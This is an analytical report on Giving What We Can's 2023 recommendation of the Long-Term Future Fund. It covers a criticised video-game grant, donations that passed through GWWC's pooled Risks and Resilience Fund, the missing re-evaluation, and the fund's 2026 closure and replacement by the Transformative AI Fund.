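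Habryka, who had been the main evaluator, agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect and probably would not make it again, but pointed out that most early software ventures produce nothing and that $100,000 buys only a few months of a good engineer's time. Another participant thought this missed part of the criticism. A game might easily fail to find an audience, but a funder should usually be able to count on getting a game. If complete failure is as common as Habryka suggested, that is a good reason to pay in stages, which the fund had not done. Someone from the fund said that paying in stages might have been a good idea, but that agreeing on clear conditions for each payment could double the time needed to evaluate an application.

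This case barely weakens GWWC's verdict. The critic chose a single striking example, worth less than 1% of what the fund paid out between January 2022 and April 2023. The fund awarded the grant when money was plentiful and its bar for funding was much lower than in 2023. But the case does support GWWC's complaint about records, since a donor who wanted to know what had happened to the $100,000 had to search for the game online.

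Zhang also replied, mainly to the critic's suggestion that donors expected analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's, and apologised if the fund had ever given that impression. The fund's average grant was about $40,000, compared with more than $5 million at GiveWell, and the fund had no randomised trials to rely on. Zhang saw its job as funding projects early when they had a small chance of very large success, so that bigger funders could later take over. Donors who wanted more rigour could give directly to established organisations such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, though Zhang warned that these were still much more speculative than GiveWell's charities.

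If Zhang is right about where the value comes from, counting successes and failures is a poor way to judge the fund. One extraordinary grant could justify dozens of failures, but Sempere's top category includes both extraordinary results and pleasant surprises. In 2023, the managers planned to have outside investigators review past grants. By the time of the argument over the video game, the fund had commissioned some work of this kind but was unhappy with the results and looking for a better approach.

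## What the recommendation did for donations, and what became of it

Donors could act on GWWC's recommendation in three ways. They could give directly to the LTFF through GWWC's platform. They could give to the Risks and Resilience Fund, a pooled fund that GWWC launched in November 2023 and divided equally between the LTFF and the ECF. Or they could let GWWC choose the causes too by giving to its "all cause bundle", which gave a third each to pooled funds for global health, animal welfare and GCRs. GWWC created these pooled funds because donors often weren't sure how to choose between two top-rated funds in the same field, according to Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* page.

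Under the 2023 rules, a $1,000 donation to the Risks and Resilience Fund sent $500 to the LTFF, and the same donation to the bundle sent it about $167. In the November 2023 question session, a forum user asked what GWWC would tell someone who had $1 million, had no preferred cause and wanted to defer completely. GWWC said it would probably suggest the bundle, which would have given the LTFF about $167,000. Townsend, who wrote the answer, called the bundle a default and admitted that GWWC had not tried to work out the best split between causes. He would personally have put everything into the Risks and Resilience Fund, which would have tripled the LTFF's share.

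### How much reached the fund

GWWC publishes the Risks and Resilience Fund's payouts. For the first two rounds it gives only the combined balance, so the totals below count half of each round.

| Year | Dollars paid to the LTFF | Pounds | Euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $148,600 | £41,300 | – |
| 2025 | $448,600 | £120,600 | €38,800 |
| 2026, to July | $128,300 | £54,300 | €22,300 |
| Total | $725,500 | £216,200 | €61,100 |

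This comes to about $1.1 million at $1.30 to the pound and $1.13 to the euro. The pooled fund took two and a half years to provide that amount, which is about what the LTFF's managers had wanted to spend each month in 2023. GWWC kept to the equal split, and by July 2026 the LTFF and the ECF had received exactly the same amount in each of the three currencies.

The 2025 figure is high because of one quarter. That July, GWWC sent Longview $325,156, while each fund's dollar share of donations in other quarters was between $25,000 and $72,000. GWWC doesn't explain the jump, though one large donor could account for it. The LTFF didn't receive its equal share until December because EA Funds was merging with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and other services for the movement.

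The pooled Risks and Resilience Fund was a small part of GWWC's business. It has taken in less than $1 million a year on average. According to *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation*, about 20,000 donors and pledgers record more than $80 million of donations with GWWC each year.

The payments in the table don't measure what the recommendation achieved. Some of this money may have come from people who used to give to the LTFF directly and switched to the pooled fund. The table also leaves out donations from anyone who saw the LTFF on GWWC's list and gave to it directly. There seems to be no published comparison of what donors gave the LTFF through GWWC's platform before and after November 2023, and no complete series of the fund's income by year.

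The charity accounts don't give a separate figure for the LTFF, because they put all four of EA Funds' grantmaking funds on one line. Effective Ventures Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* shows income of £4.27 million on that line, and its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* shows £1.67 million. The line for donations through GWWC's platform fell even further, from £8.43 million to £0.82 million, presumably because GWWC became independent in August 2024 and began handling the money itself. The drop in the funds' income therefore doesn't show that donors lost interest in the LTFF.

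EA Funds also had a public dashboard that broke donations down by fund. It covered individual donors, including those who used GWWC's platform, but left out institutions, and some of the largest individual donors gave by other routes.

### Why a rise in donations would prove little

The effect of the recommendation would be hard to isolate even with good monthly figures. GWWC had already endorsed EA Funds as a trusted evaluator in 2022, so comparing the months before and after November 2023 would mostly measure the effect of renewing an endorsement. Losing the endorsement might have affected donations more, but GWWC never tested that.

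The recommendation also came during Open Philanthropy's two-for-one matching offer, which was worth up to $3.5 million to the LTFF and ran for six months from August 2023. The EA Infrastructure Fund, another EA Funds programme, had the same offer. Open Philanthropy would not match gifts from funders who gave the two funds a combined total of more than $5 million a year, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. It also required both funds to keep operating broadly as before.

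Claire Zabel, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the aim of the match was to make the two funds less dependent on Open Philanthropy's opinion of them while giving them time to find other supporters. If Open Philanthropy had matched gifts from other very large funders, the funds might have come to depend on those funders instead. Zabel warned donors not to read the match as "a strong endorsement", although Open Philanthropy's experience suggested that the funds had reasonable processes. Without the match, the money would probably have gone to Open Philanthropy's other grants for the long-term future.

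The fund also made its own appeal for donations on 29 August, in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023). By mid-September, donors needed to give only $650,000 more to use up the match, and they had done so by 21 December. GWWC's recommendation had been public for only about a month by then.

The fund could plausibly have raised the $650,000 without GWWC. It had expected about $120,000 a month from donors, and EA Funds usually received four or five times as much in December as in other months. At those rates, about $300,000 would have arrived between mid-September and the end of November, and another $325,000 to $400,000 in the first three weeks of December if donations came in evenly. That totals $625,000 to $700,000, without the extra money that the match and the appeal should have attracted. The recommendation may still have helped, but how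 quickly the match filled is not evidence that it did.

GWWC's donors also did not necessarily bring in extra money from Open Philanthropy. If someone read the recommendation in early December and gave the LTFF $500, Open Philanthropy would have matched it with $1,000. But donors used up the whole matching offer more than a month before its deadline, so somebody else would probably have claimed that $1,000 a little later. After 21 December, EA Funds suggested that donors without a strong preference between the two funds consider the EA Infrastructure Fund, which still had matching money left. That may have drawn donations away from the LTFF in the last days of the year, so low donations in those days would not have shown that the recommendation failed either.

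GWWC has tried to measure its overall influence on giving, rather than the effect of this recommendation. In *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, Whitfield (2025) estimates that GWWC caused about $24 million of value to go to highly effective charities and funds over those two years, or $6 for every $1 it spent. With a sceptic's assumptions for every input, the estimate falls to $0.90 per $1. Whitfield used donor surveys to help estimate how much people would have given anyway. Roughly three-quarters of the estimated impact came from pledges.

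These headline results don't isolate the effect of any single recommendation. If a donor moves $1,000 from a GiveWell charity to the LTFF because of GWWC's list, GWWC's multiplier stays the same as long as GWWC counts both as highly effective. The evaluation is useful to someone deciding whether to fund GWWC, but it doesn't show how much the LTFF gained from the 2023 recommendation.

### No second review

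GWWC did not review the LTFF again. Its 2024 round covered no GCR funds, and its 2025 round covered only GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute. By 2025 the reviews were more thorough, taking about 20 researcher-days per organisation, twice the 2023 average, according to GWWC's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators*.

When Giving What We Can announced its 2025 results, it named the LTFF, the ECF and the Animal Welfare Fund among its next priorities for re-evaluation because it had last examined all three in 2023. EA Funds closed the LTFF in August 2026, before the re-evaluation took place. By then, the recommendation had been based on one short review for two years and nine months. GWWC accurately assured donors that the Risks and Resilience Fund would always follow its latest research, but its latest research on this field was from 2023.

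In 2023 GWWC blamed the LTFF's main weaknesses on a shortage of staff that the fund was already trying to fix. Effective Ventures' accounts list hiring a full-time chair for the LTFF among EA Funds' objectives for the year to June 2024. The next year's accounts mention hiring a full-time chair only for the Animal Welfare Fund. GWWC could have used a second review to check whether the LTFF's slow replies and thin records could still be considered temporary.

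### Why the LTFF closed

The managers stepped back because they had other work they thought would do more good. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's outgoing lead adds that AI safety had gained many other funders since 2017, when the LTFF was one of few. Some of the grants the lead found most exciting, such as payments to individuals or for-profit companies and support for work close to policy, were also legally awkward for CEA. Over time, the lead had begun to consider a narrower range of grants because of CEA's practical constraints. The lead thought this caution was reasonable for CEA but did not want to keep working under it.

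EA Funds could have given the LTFF's name to a new team. The outgoing lead opposed this, arguing that the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people and that a new team should not inherit a reputation it had not earned.

### The Transformative AI Fund

The successor has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously ran an AI grantmaking programme at the Astralis Foundation. The fund mainly makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 to individuals and new projects. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page says the fund pays for biosecurity and nuclear work only where they overlap with AI. It can also support a few projects on other questions, such as whether digital minds could have experiences that matter morally.

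EA Funds has made promises that address GWWC's two criticisms of the LTFF. It plans to publish quarterly reports that explain representative grants, and it calls fast, reliable replies a top priority. It has not yet announced a target response time because it does not want to commit to one before it is confident of meeting it. It expects replies to be slower at first. This is more sensible than repeating the LTFF's eight-week promise, but it still gives applicants little to plan around.

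GWWC lists the new fund on its platform but does not recommend it. Its *Transformative AI Fund* page says the 2023 conclusion doesn't apply to it because the managers are new and the remit is slightly different. This seems right, since the LTFF's selection process relied so heavily on individual managers. The same reasoning suggests that GWWC should have revisited the LTFF sooner, because its chair was leaving around the time of the original review.

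The LTFF's managers gave the new fund roughly $1 million from their remaining balance. GWWC considers this a positive signal, because the managers could have granted the money themselves. The signal is fairly weak, because the gift was about a quarter of the balance, which implies a balance of about $4 million, and the managers kept control of up to three-quarters of it. They also wanted the new fund to have enough money to start making grants and building a record. Caleb Parikh, who had led the LTFF, stayed on as an adviser.

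Most of the other $3 million was due to go through Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking platform that Habryka started. Evaluators on the platform rank projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give them. When several funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. The LTFF's managers moved onto the platform almost all the applications they had permission to share, and Habryka and the outgoing lead planned to take part in the first round. Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's money to avoid an apparent conflict of interest.

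Some donors who gave because of the 2023 recommendation have therefore helped to start a fund that GWWC does not yet recommend. This isn't improper, since they trusted the LTFF's managers to choose the recipients, but it shows that a donation can end up being allocated through a different process from the one GWWC examined.

GWWC expects to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, once there are enough grants to examine, and EA Funds has agreed to take part.

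### Where the pooled money goes now

Longview is closing the ECF as well, so the Risks and Resilience Fund has lost both of its recipients. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* sets October 2026 as the cut-off for donations. GWWC will divide donations made before then between the LTFF and the ECF for their final rounds in late 2026, because it thinks both can still spend the money well.

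The destination of later donations is uncertain. GWWC wanted to complete several GCR reviews in 2026 and approached eight evaluators, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready. GWWC aimed to have results by December. If they are favourable, the nuclear fund will probably receive part of the money donated between October and December. It won't receive all of it, because GWWC wants the pooled fund to suit donors with different views about which risks matter most. GWWC will hold the rest, or all of it if the nuclear fund fails its review, until it finishes its early 2027 reviews. It expects to resume quarterly payments from the second quarter.

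GWWC currently recommends its own pooled fund for reducing GCRs but no outside fund in the field. It argues that a better-informed decision is worth a few months' delay. That delay matters to a donor who thinks the next year or two of AI development could be decisive. GWWC suggests that people who want their money used sooner consider the Transformative AI Fund, the nuclear fund or Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, though it has not finished evaluating any of them.

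If the 2027 reviews find no evaluator that GWWC can rely on, its researchers expect to consult experts and choose the recipients themselves.
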